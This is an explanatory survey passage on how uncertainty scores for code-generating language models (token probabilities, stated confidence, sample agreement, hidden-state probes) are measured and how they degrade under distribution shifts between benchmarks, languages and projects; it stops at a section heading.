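# Uncertainty estimates for code-generating models under distribution shift

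## What is an uncertainty estimate for generated code, and what is a distribution shift?

A code-generating model is a large language model that turns a description of a programming task into a program, one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. Some of the programs are wrong, and a reader often cannot tell which by looking. An uncertainty estimate is a number, attached to a program or its task, that should indicate how likely the program is to be correct. A system can use this number to decide whether to use the program, send it for further checks or withhold it. People use example tasks to train the model, to choose a cut-off for the estimate and sometimes to train the estimator. A distribution shift is a difference between those example tasks and the tasks the system is given later.

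Suppose a function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. One program compares every pair, while another compares only adjacent numbers. The second program gives the right answer for many lists, but for the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a limit of 0.5, it finds gaps of 4.0 and 3.9 and returns "no", although the first and last numbers are 0.1 apart. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs that differ in this way, both generated by the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama, which gave their tokens similar average probabilities.

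A full test suite would expose the second program, but as Klassert (2026) points out in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, real projects often have incomplete tests and loosely specified requirements. A model can write the missing tests, but Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* that nothing guarantees those tests capture the specification. Having the model deliberate longer costs money. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) measured a median of about 1,100 extra tokens for each program judged by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. A score that takes little compute can at least help choose which programs to check with a more expensive method.

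### What counts as correct

Most of this research counts a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, which the model does not see. Researchers who study summaries or essays have no such label and must rely on human or machine judges. Tests can still mislabel code, because an incomplete test suite can wrongly pass the adjacent-pairs program, and a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in real Python projects. Of the completions that reproduced the original line exactly, 6.89% still failed some test, because the outcomes of those tests depended on the network or the order of execution.

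Code models also differ from image classifiers in what they assign probabilities to. An image classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, which can be used directly as its confidence in that label. A code model outputs probabilities for the next token, and only running the finished program shows whether it is correct. The model doesn't output a probability that the program will pass, so every uncertainty signal has to estimate that probability indirectly.

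The text of a program is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses "token fragility" to describe how one flipped operator or off-by-one index can break an entire program, whereas a wrong word usually doesn't ruin prose. Conversely, two correct sorting routines may share hardly any lines.

### Four families of signal

**Token probabilities** cost almost nothing, because the model computes them while writing. Spiess and colleagues use two summaries of them, the average over the program's tokens and the product. In a program of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, the average is 0.99 and the product is 0.13. If one of those tokens drops to 0.2, the average barely moves (0.986) while the product falls to 0.03. The product therefore registers a single doubtful token, but it also penalises length, and a long correct program can end up with a tiny score.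 A third option is entropy, which takes in the alternatives that the model did not choose. At each position it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and it is high when the probability spreads over many candidates. *Code Is More Than Text* averages only the five highest entropies in a program, so that a few shaky positions do not vanish among hundreds of routine ones. The trouble with the whole family is that a token probability measures how likely a piece of text is as a continuation, and idiomatic code with a bug in it can be a very likely continuation.

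**Stated confidence** comes from a second prompt that shows the model the task and the program and asks for an assessment. The model can write a number, such as 80%, or answer True or False. For a True or False answer, the signal is the probability of the token "True", often divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Campos and colleagues ask for Yes or No and call the more probable answer the model's verdict. A signal can then be used to predict whether the verdict is correct, as well as whether the program is correct. If the model rejects a broken program, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct, so a signal can do well on one target and badly on the other. Campos and colleagues class the probability of "Yes" as an output probability, but it fits better here because it is the probability of an answer about the program, not of the program's own tokens. Klassert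 warns that models tend to be overconfident and that their answers depend on the wording of the prompt.

**Agreement among samples** needs several programs for the same task. In the version that Wei and colleagues describe, a system runs the programs on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs. It then computes the entropy over the groups, using the formula above with groups in place of tokens. Six programs that behave alike give an entropy of 0, and an even split into two groups gives log 2, about 0.69. The method needs inputs but no expected outputs, so it works without a proper test suite. Sharma and David, in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), form the groups by symbolic execution, a technique that reasons about a program's behaviour for whole classes of inputs at once. EigenScore, one of the signals that Campos and colleagues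 test, measures how widely the model's internal states spread across the samples, without running any programs.

All of these scores rely on the assumption that correct programs will be similar to each other and incorrect ones will differ, but this is not always true. Wei and colleagues show a task on which Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote three different-looking programs with the same counting error, so the entropy was 0. These scores also describe the task as a whole, so they cannot be used to choose between samples.

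**Probes on hidden states** read the inside of the model. For every token, each layer of the network produces a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, from which later layers eventually compute the next-token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such vector h and returns a probability that the program is correct. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

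where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on programs whose test results they already have. Campos and colleagues train on 512 passing and 512 failing programs and take h at the last token of the prompt that asks for the verdict. Klassert also tries small neural networks and decision trees in place of the regression. Once trained, a probe adds next to no cost. It does require access to the model's internals, and it requires labelled programs, which come from some particular set of tasks.

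### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the programs with a score of 0.8 should pass. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct programs above incorrect ones, whatever scale the scores use.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the programs into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and pass rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

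ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |pass rateₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of programs in bin m and N the total. The Brier score does without bins. With pᵢ for the stated probability and yᵢ for the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), it is the mean squared error

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and lower is better. A Brier score means little until one knows how hard the tasks were. The usual yardstick is a forecaster who states the overall pass rate r for every program and so scores r(1 − r). The Brier skill score is the relative improvement over that forecaster:

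skill = 1 − B / (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the constant forecast has a skill of 0, and any forecast worse than the constant one has a negative skill. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Among all pairs of one passing and one failing program, it is the fraction in which the passing program has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

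Suppose a model writes 100 programs, a signal scores each of them 0.95, and 70 pass. All the programs fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Each of the 70 × 30 pairs of a passing and a failing program is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Changing every score to 0.70 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the ranking useless. The last row of the table adds a signal with the opposite fault, which ranks programs well but is poorly calibrated.

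| Scores for the 100 programs | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for all | 0.25 | 0.273 | −0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 for all | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 for those that pass, 0.55 for those that fail | 0.41 | 0.177 | +0.16 | 1.0 |

The last signal separates the programs perfectly and has the worst ECE of the three. Its ECE also depends on the bins. With four equal bins instead of ten, both scores fall in the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.08. Spiess and colleagues call the case in the middle row "bucket collapse" and warn about it. If a signal carries no information, the standard method of rescaling it against known outcomes moves all scores to the pass rate, and the ECE then looks excellent. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compares methods for image, text and advertising data, also warns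 that always predicting the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no information about the individual case. An ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence. Some signals, such as a sum of ranks, are not probabilities, so only the AUROC makes sense for them.

AUROC can also mislead when it pools programs from different problems. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem, of which nine pass, and ten for a hard problem, of which one passes. A signal that gives 0.9 to every program for the easy problem and 0.1 to every program for the hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty programs. But it doesn't help choose among the ten programs for either problem, so the within-problem AUROC, which compares only programs written for the same problem, is 0.5. Campos and colleagues report both the pooled and within-problem AUROC, and treat the difference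 as the part of the pooled AUROC that comes from telling easy problems from hard ones.

### From a score to a decision

A system acts on a score by accepting programs that score at or above a threshold and abstaining on the rest, which may mean discarding them, running tests or calling a person. Coverage is the share of programs accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Some papers report selective accuracy, which is one minus the selective risk. With the last signal in the table and a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts 70 programs, all correct, so coverage is 0.70 and risk is 0. With a constant score, the system accepts either everything, at a risk of 0.30, or nothing, whatever the threshold.

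Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the risk. The effect on risk depends on the programs at the very top of the ranking, and the AUROC gives only loose information about these because it averages over all pairs. Rathnasuriya and Yang call a failing program with a score in that top region an "overconfident failure". A handful of these can keep the risk high at a strict threshold even when the overall ranking is decent.

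### What can shift

A distribution shift is a difference in the joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and outcomes between the source tasks used for fitting and the target tasks that come later. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), either or both factors can change. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes et al., 2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, calls the change covariate shift if only the inputs change, label shift if only the relation between input and outcome changes, and full shift if both do.

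For generated code, let x be a task together with a program, and let y be the test result. If the tests are deterministic, x determines y, so moving to new tasks changes only p(x). This change can still make decisions based only on a score less reliable. Among programs with a score of 0.9, 90% may pass on the source tasks and 60% on the target tasks, even though no individual program has changed its behaviour.

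A program for an unfamiliar task still passes or fails its tests, so researchers can compute every measure above on the target tasks. That isn't possible in some image tests. Ovadia and colleagues also tested their classifiers on pictures that belonged to none of the known classes. No answer could be right for these pictures, so the team could only check whether confidence fell.

"Fitted on other tasks" can refer to three different objects, so a claim that a signal still works under a shift means little unless the reader knows which object changed.

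- **The model.** Its developers trained it on some body of code and text, and the target tasks may or may not resemble that material.
- **The score.** A probe is the clearest case. Campos and colleagues train one on LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic contest problems, and apply it to BigCodeBench, whose tasks call for practical work with software libraries. The code model stays the same throughout. Signals without a trained component can still contain fitted choices, such as how many tokens to average over.
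- **The threshold.** *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) measures disagreement among samples, which takes no labelled programs, but then selects the cut-off by cross-validation on training data. Sharma and David set theirs by looking at the distribution of entropies.

A threshold can fail even when the score still ranks programs equally well. If every score on the target tasks is 0.1 higher than it would have been on the source tasks, the ranking and the AUROC do not change, but the old threshold now accepts programs it would have rejected, and the selective risk rises.

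The model is the hardest of the three to study, because outsiders mostly do not know what it was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies and found training data among the topics on which they disclose least. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it publishes results. Open weights do not solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose downloadable models appear in many of the experiments on code, averaged 30 points out of 100. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. California and the European Union now require summaries of training datasets (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but a summary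 will rarely show whether a particular programming problem was in the data.

Researchers have responded in two ways. Some assume a benchmark is new to the model without checking. Hupkes and colleagues call this an "assumed shift" and found that it is becoming more common, probably because training corpora are now so large and so often private. Others define the shift relative to the data used to fit the uncertainty score or its threshold, which they control. The second approach is cleaner but narrower. When a probe trained on LiveCodeBench still works on BigCodeBench, the code model may have seen problems from both during its own training, so the result is little evidence of how the probe would perform on tasks that are also new to the model.

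## How are shifts in programming tasks built, and why can they spoil an estimate?

To test an uncertainty signal under a shift, researchers need two sets of tasks that differ in a known way. They usually split an existing benchmark, or fit the signal on one benchmark and test it on another, rather than write new tasks. The available benchmarks therefore largely determine which shifts they have studied.

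### Four benchmarks

HumanEval contains 164 hand-written Python problems. For each one, the model gets the first line of a function and a description, and writes the rest. The original problems had only 9.6 tests each on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has the same problems but averages 764 tests each. ChatGPT wrote one function that was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It passed every original test, although its last step turned the sorted list into a set, which does not keep the order. Across 26 models, the new tests lowered pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each problem. MBPP+ similarly adds tests to a set of introductory Python exercises. It has 378 tasks and 35 times as many tests as the original, according to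 *Benchmarks*, the EvalPlus team's web page for both sets.

LiveCodeBench (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of programming-contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem comes with its release date and a rating of easy, medium or hard. The 2024 version had 511 problems with about 17 tests each, and later releases have added more.

BigCodeBench replaces puzzles with 1,140 Python tasks that call functions from 139 software libraries and cover seven domains. Small models score much lower on it than on the function-level sets. In tests by Rathnasuriya and Yang, the open-weight code model OpenCoder-8B passed 78.0% of HumanEval+, 71.2% of MBPP+ and 23.8% of BigCodeBench.

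### What each split isolates

No split changes exactly one thing. The last column of the table lists what tends to change along with the intended difference.

| Source and target differ in | What stays the same | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Release date of the problem | Websites, task format | Difficulty, style of the contests |
| Organisation, project or module | Language, kind of task | Size and quality of the code base |
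| Programmer | The problem | Skill |
| Tokens or syntax tree | The problem | How unusual the programs are |
| Programming language | The problem | Pass rate, build errors, amount of training data |
| Library domain | Task format, style of the tests | Difficulty |
| Benchmark | Often the language | Subject, format, tests, difficulty |
| Isolated functions or whole repositories | Often the language | Nearly everything |

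A split by release date is the only one of these designs that directly addresses the code model's own training data. A model cannot have trained on a problem that appeared after its training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems released since November 2023, the cutoff date OpenAI gave for it. DeepSeek's code model showed a similar drop for problems released after August 2023. These drops suggest that the models had trained on some of the older problems. A new contest problem can still closely resemble an old one, though, so a late release date doesn't guarantee that the task is unfamiliar.

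Posing the same problems in another programming language keeps the algorithmic content fixed. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) does this for LiveCodeBench in twelve languages. Many LeetCode problems ask for a Python function, so the team rewrote the tests for those problems as plain text input and output, which a program in any language can read and print. But if a probe trains on a problem in Python and the test set contains the same problem in C++, the probe can score well just by recognising the problem. Campos and colleagues avoid this by using the same split of problems for Python, C++ and Java.

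Switching benchmarks is an easy way to create a shift, but the results are hard to interpret because several things change at once. Going from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench changes the subject matter, prompt format, tests and difficulty. Researchers can create a milder shift by fitting a score on six of BigCodeBench's seven library domains and testing it on the seventh, which keeps the prompt format and style of testing the same. Klassert studies transfer both between benchmarks and between programming domains.

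The shift from isolated functions to whole repositories is closest to how people use these models. A HumanEval function is self-contained, while a function in a real project may depend on code in other files, and its tests run only if the project builds. If an uncertainty score fails on repository code, the experiment alone cannot show which of these differences caused the failure.

### CodeS and other early shift benchmarks

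The first dedicated shift benchmark for code dealt with reading programs rather than writing them. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, trained models to look at a finished program and name the problem it solves, out of 75, 250 or 800 possibilities. Li, Chen and Yang had split Java code by project, programmer and date a year earlier, in work that measured uncertainty directly. Hu and colleagues added Python and finer-grained splits, and built five shifts:

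- For the task shift, they left some problems out of training altogether.
- For the programmer shift, they picked programmers at random and kept all their submissions for the target set.
- For the time shift, they sorted the submissions for each problem by date and held out the newest.
- For the token shift, they counted how often each token occurs and held out programs with tokens that the other programs rarely or never use.
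- For the syntax-tree shift, they measured the distance between the programs' syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest, and held out the programs furthest on average from the rest.

The time shift here differs from LiveCodeBench's. The problems are old and only the solutions are new.

On the set with 75 Python problems, a convolutional network without pre-training dropped from 97.5% to 61.0% accuracy under the token shift and from 97.0% to 71.2% under the syntax-tree shift. It lost 4.9 points under the time shift and almost nothing with new programmers. CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on six programming languages, lost only 1.6 points under the token shift but 12.5 under the syntax-tree shift, and it gained slightly on newer programs. The token and syntax-tree splits are designed to select the most unusual programs, so their large drops reflect extreme cases more than ordinary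 use of a deployed model. Under the task shift, accuracy is necessarily zero because the right answer is not among the options.

The team also tried four detectors, which are methods meant to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The simplest uses the probability of the model's top answer. With the convolutional network, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 for programs from unseen problems but 0.48 for programs by unseen programmers. This AUROC measures how well the detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

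*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused CodeS to test five pre-trained models. On the 75-problem set, the syntax-tree shift lowered their accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points, yet none of nine detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.59. A system that abstains only on inputs that look unfamiliar would have let most of those extra errors through. On the 800-problem set, a syntax-tree shift built the same way raised accuracy by one or two points. Across seven kinds of task, shifts in tokens and in programming language did the most damage, while shifts to new programmers and new dates did little.

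Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, grouped JavaScript functions the way companies organise software, by organisation, project and folder (which they treat as a module). They removed from the test data every group that also occurred in the training data. They then gave each model a few examples, either from the same group as the test functions or from random other groups. The difference in performance between these two conditions measures how much performance the model loses because of the shift.

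The shift lowered scores considerably when the task was summarising code. CodeT5, a model with 700 million parameters, scored 17.7 after training on 32 examples from the right organisation and 6.3 after training on 32 random ones. (The scale is BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text and runs to 100.) For generating code, the scores were 16.4 and 14.4 on CodeBLEU, a variant for programs. With eight examples from the right folder, CodeT5 did slightly worse than with random ones. Codex, an OpenAI model with over 100 billion parameters, gained much more from relevant examples in its prompt, scoring 23.9 against 16.8 for new organisations. Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that code generation was so hard for CodeT5 that the shift hardly affected its scores.

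CodeS and the JavaScript study contributed designs for shifts and early evidence that a shift's name is a poor predictor of its size, but neither answers the question about uncertainty in generated programs. CodeS includes no code generation, and the JavaScript study uses CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference program, so a correct program written differently can score badly.

### When only the pass rate changes

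The mildest failure leaves the ranking intact. Suppose a score is calibrated on the source tasks and the target tasks are harder. Bayes' rule, written in odds, splits the chance that a program with score s is correct into two factors:

P(pass | s) / P(fail | s) = [p(s | pass) / p(s | fail)] · [r / (1 − r)]

The first factor is how much more often passing programs get this score than failing ones do. The second depends only on the pass rate r. If the first factor is the same on the source and target tasks, only the second needs replacing. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds, this gives

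logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(r_target) − logit(r_source)

Campos and colleagues provide pass rates for one model on one pool of problems. Programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, passed 41.7% of the time in Python and 24.0% in C++. Take a program with a calibrated score of 0.70 on the Python scale:

- The log-odds of 0.70 are 0.847.
- The log-odds of the two pass rates are −0.335 for Python and −1.153 for C++, a change of −0.818.
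- The new log-odds are 0.847 − 0.818 = 0.029, which corresponds to a probability of 0.51.

So a program that seemed fairly likely to be correct has close to an even chance. Every score moves by the same amount in log-odds, so the ranking stays the same. To accept only programs with at least a 70% chance of being correct in C++, a system would have to raise its threshold on the old scale from 0.70 to 0.84.

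The correction depends heavily on how one measures the pass rates. Ivanova and colleagues report 36.6% in Python and 31.1% in C++ for the same model, using only the newest problems and sampling less randomly. With those figures, a score of 0.70 becomes 0.65. A change of benchmark can require a much larger correction. If the formula held between MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, OpenCoder's pass rates would turn a score of 0.70 into 0.23.

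The formula makes the strong assumption that passing programs have the same distribution of scores on the source and target tasks, and that failing programs do too. This assumption can fail when the score already accounts for the target tasks being harder. If a score is still calibrated in C++, its average there has already fallen to 0.24, and applying the correction would count the difficulty twice.

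The published figures for Qwen3-Coder allow a rough check of the assumption on a related signal, the model's own verdict. Its acceptance rates and its accuracy as a judge imply that it accepts about 72% of its correct Python programs but only 53% of its correct C++ programs, and that it wrongly accepts about a quarter of failing programs in both languages. For this signal, the assumption roughly holds for failing programs but not for passing ones. The change of language lowered the pass rate and also made the verdict less informative, and the formula can correct only for the lower pass rate.

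### When the ranking changes

In the more serious case, the relation between score and correctness changes. Programs with high scores may then be only slightly more likely to pass than those with low scores, or even less likely.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found that a change of benchmark can reverse the relation between average token probability and correctness. For CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval+, correct programs averaged 0.962 and incorrect ones 0.956. On BigCodeBench, the incorrect programs had the higher average, 0.956 against 0.943. The order also reversed for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, while for DeepSeek-Coder-7B and OpenCoder-8B correct programs kept a very slightly higher average. The formula from the previous section cannot correct a reversal because it preserves the order of the scores. Flipping the scores would correct it, but only labelled programs from the target tasks can show that a flip is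 needed.

A change of language can spoil an estimate by introducing a new kind of error. A C++ program may use the right algorithm but fail to compile because of a type mismatch. A signal that responds mainly to the algorithm would still rank this program among the most likely to be correct, which would have been right for the Python version.

### When the score tracked something else

A score can also work on the source tasks for a reason that has little to do with the program. For example, if the hard problems in a contest set have long descriptions, a probe trained on that set could rank programs well by responding to prompt length. On library tasks, a prompt may be long only because it describes the output format carefully, and the probe's ranking would then be close to guessing.

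Problem difficulty is a subtler case. Campos and colleagues tested for it by training a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder on the three language sets, this probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that also had the finished program. Within problems, the prompt-only probe was close to chance, at 0.514. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC was 0.720 with the prompt alone and 0.851 with the program added, so the program helped a good deal for that model.

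Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the score is used. A score that identifies hard problems helps decide where to focus testing, and the model may well find the same sorts of problem hard on a new benchmark. There is no similar reason to expect a score that tracks prompt length to carry over. A test that uses only source data may not distinguish the two kinds of score.

### Other explanations for a drop

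When a signal gets worse on the target tasks, the shift named in the experiment's title is only one suspect.

**Difficulty** affects the measurement even if the signal is unchanged. A signal that only separates easy problems from hard ones, like the one in the earlier twenty-program example, drops to a pooled AUROC of 0.5 on a target set of equally hard problems. LiveCodeBench's ratings let researchers match the mix of easy and hard problems, but contest websites assign these ratings for human participants, and different problems may be hard for a model.

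**Contamination**, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data, can make a signal look better on old tasks than it is. A model that has memorised a solution gives its tokens high probability, and the program passes. Confidence and correctness then agree because of memorisation, which is absent on new problems. Ivanova and colleagues found that signs of leaked problems vary by programming language, so comparing languages on the same problems can still mean comparing memorised tasks with new ones. Jain and colleagues also found a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, that do well on HumanEval and poorly on LiveCodeBench, which suggests that they overfit the older benchmark.

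**Weak tests** label some wrong programs as correct. Suppose 60% of programs are correct on both the source and target tasks, but the source tests miss 30% of the wrong ones. The measured pass rate on the source is then 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.72. A score calibrated to 0.72 will look overconfident on a target with thorough tests, even though the model is equally good on both tasks. Test counts suggest that benchmarks vary widely in thoroughness. LiveCodeBench has 17 tests per problem and HumanEval+ has 764, although a few well-chosen tests can catch more wrong programs than many redundant ones.

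**Formatting and build errors** make a program fail for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. In Ivanova and colleagues' converted problems, for instance, the expected output separates list items with spaces, so a program that prints Python's brackets and commas fails. Such errors may also affect Qwen2.5-Coder's result on BigCodeBench. The model is level with DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ but passes only 8.2% of BigCodeBench, compared with DeepSeek-Coder's 20.6%. If many of its failures are malformed answers, its reversed confidence gap is weaker evidence of how token probabilities relate to faulty logic.

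Filtering a model's outputs can also distort its measured pass rate. Campos and colleagues discard answers without code, programs that would make the judging prompt too long, and duplicates. Of the ten programs sampled per problem, about 80% remain for Qwen3-Coder in Python and 83% in C++. If a model often writes the same correct solution twice, discarding duplicates lowers its measured pass rate, possibly more in one language than in another.

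**Choices made on target data** hide a drop in performance rather than cause one. A probe can read any of a model's layers, and the best layer on the source tasks may not be the best on the target tasks. Trying 49 layers on the target tasks and reporting the best one uses labels that a deployed system would not have, and part of the reported result is due to chance. Reversing a score's direction after seeing a target AUROC of 0.4 raises the AUROC to 0.6, but this is also an illegitimate use of target labels.

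### Controls for a sound design

The basic control is to split by problem, so that all programs for one problem fall on the same side of the split. Everything adjustable, including the layer, the direction of the score, any rescaling and the threshold, should be set using only the source tasks. Campos and colleagues choose layers this way.

A drop in performance also has to be compared with something. One reference is the same signal fitted on the target tasks. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench has an AUROC of 0.844 there and 0.656 on BigCodeBench. A probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reaches only 0.688 on that benchmark, so most of the gap comes from BigCodeBench being harder to predict. A second reference is a crude predictor, such as prompt length or the difficulty rating, which shows how much of the performance can be achieved without any knowledge of the program. A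 third is a random split, which gives a rough idea of how much variation to expect without any shift. Hu and colleagues included one and found that accuracy differed by at most 1.03 points between its halves.

Experimenters should report the pass rate on both sets, how many programs they discarded and why, and build failures separately from wrong answers. They should report within-problem AUROC alongside the pooled figure, and a Brier skill score alongside any calibration error. For problems with public solutions, they should compare release dates with the model's training cutoff.

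Ten programs for one problem are not independent evidence, so Campos and colleagues compute error bars by resampling whole problems 2,000 times. They also repeat each experiment on three different partitions of the data. Rerunning one configuration on another machine changed their AUROC values by up to 0.02 on identical programs, so they don't interpret single differences smaller than that.

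## What did the first experiments, on predicting tokens and method names, find?

Yufei Li and co-authors ran the first systematic tests of uncertainty scores on shifted code, in two studies from 2021 and 2024. In both, the model fills in one missing piece of a Java function, either a token or the function's name, rather than writing a whole program. The researchers then compare its answer with what the programmer wrote.

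### Small networks on seven Java projects

Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, collected seven large open-source projects, including Hadoop, Gradle and Elasticsearch. They trained two small networks from scratch. One uses an attention layer to predict a method's name from its body. The other predicts a missing token from its context and has a single layer after the one that turns tokens into vectors. They tested both networks on later releases, on other projects and on code by other programmers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions before and after each shift.

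| Shift | Method names | Missing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Releases from 2013 to 2021 | 30.0 → 29.1 | 45.5 → 44.3 |
| Spring to Gradle | 28.5 → 27.3 | 48.4 → 40.1 |
| Hibernate to Hadoop | 55.0 → 28.4 | 50.8 → 39.2 |
| Presto to Elasticsearch | 47.4 → 20.1 | 50.4 → 40.1 |
| One Elasticsearch author to another (worst of three) | 45.7 → 23.3 | 47.8 → 44.4 |

Accuracy fell by less than 3% of its original value across seven years of releases, by up to 58% across projects and by up to 49% across authors. The small drop over time is weak evidence that the networks cope with new code, because much of the code in later releases was probably unchanged. Li, Chen and Yang note that most files in a project stay the same from one release to the next. The network trained on Spring lost little accuracy on Gradle, but it named only 28.5% of Spring's own methods correctly, so its accuracy had less room to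 fall.

The token network's performance fell less than the naming network's under most shifts, and the team concluded that simple architectures are more robust. The experiment can't establish that, because the two networks differed in task as well as architecture. A missing token is often a bracket or keyword, which Java's grammar largely determines in any project, while method names follow local conventions.

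### Five ways to score an answer

The baseline in both studies is the probability of the network's top answer. The other five methods adjust that probability or replace it.

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs l, one for each possible answer, by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σₖ exp(l_k / T)

A T above 1 makes the network less confident without changing its top answer. Researchers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct answers in a validation set. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), adjusting this one number cut an image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, but the validation and test images came from the same distribution. A T chosen before a shift may no longer calibrate the network well after it.

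Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same input several times and averages the outputs. An answer counts as uncertain if its average probability is low or if the probabilities vary a lot between runs.

A deep ensemble does the same with separate networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several copies of a network, five by default, from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Copies of a large pre-trained model probably vary less, since they all start from the same weights.

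Mutation testing makes many slightly damaged copies of a trained network, for example by adding noise to the weights or swapping two neurons. It then measures the share of copies that give a different answer from the original. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) designed this score to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier. Such images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a little damage to the network is enough to change the label.

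Dissector follows an answer through the layers of the network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *DISSECTOR*, start from the idea that confidence should grow from layer to layer when a model can handle the input. The method trains a small classifier on each of several layers to predict the answer from that layer alone. It then compares the model's final answer with its strongest rival at that layer:

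support = p(final answer) / (p(final answer) + p(strongest rival))

If the final answer has a probability of 0.1 at an early layer and its rival has 0.3, the support is 0.25. If the probabilities at a later layer are 0.6 and 0.2, the support is 0.75. The score is a weighted average of the support over the layers. These classifiers resemble the probes on hidden states described earlier, but they predict the answer itself rather than whether it is correct.

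### Finding mistakes in the small networks

On code from the source projects, the best method depended on the network. For method names, Monte Carlo dropout distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.90, and Dissector did about as well. The top probability ranged from 0.56 to 0.87. For missing tokens, the order reversed. The top probability had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for Dissector and 0.50, which is chance level, for dropout.

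Li, Chen and Yang attribute the reversal to depth, arguing that methods which compare layers or units need a network with several layers. That is plausible for Dissector. For dropout, a simpler explanation is that their list of settings shows no dropout in the token network, and without it every run gives the same output. The Brier scores are consistent with this. If every answer scored 1, the Brier score would equal the error rate, and on the seven-project data the two figures are 0.543 and 0.546.

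Temperature scaling also failed in some cases. On method names from Hibernate, it lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.52. Its Brier score was 0.549, almost equal to the network's accuracy of 0.550, as would happen if every answer had a confidence near 0. The fitted temperature was apparently so large that it flattened all the probabilities. The code was familiar, so distribution shift wasn't the cause.

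Under the shift between authors, all five scores got worse at finding mistakes as accuracy fell. Dropout and Dissector held up best for method names, and the top probability, with or without temperature scaling, held up best for tokens.

### CodeLlama under graded shifts

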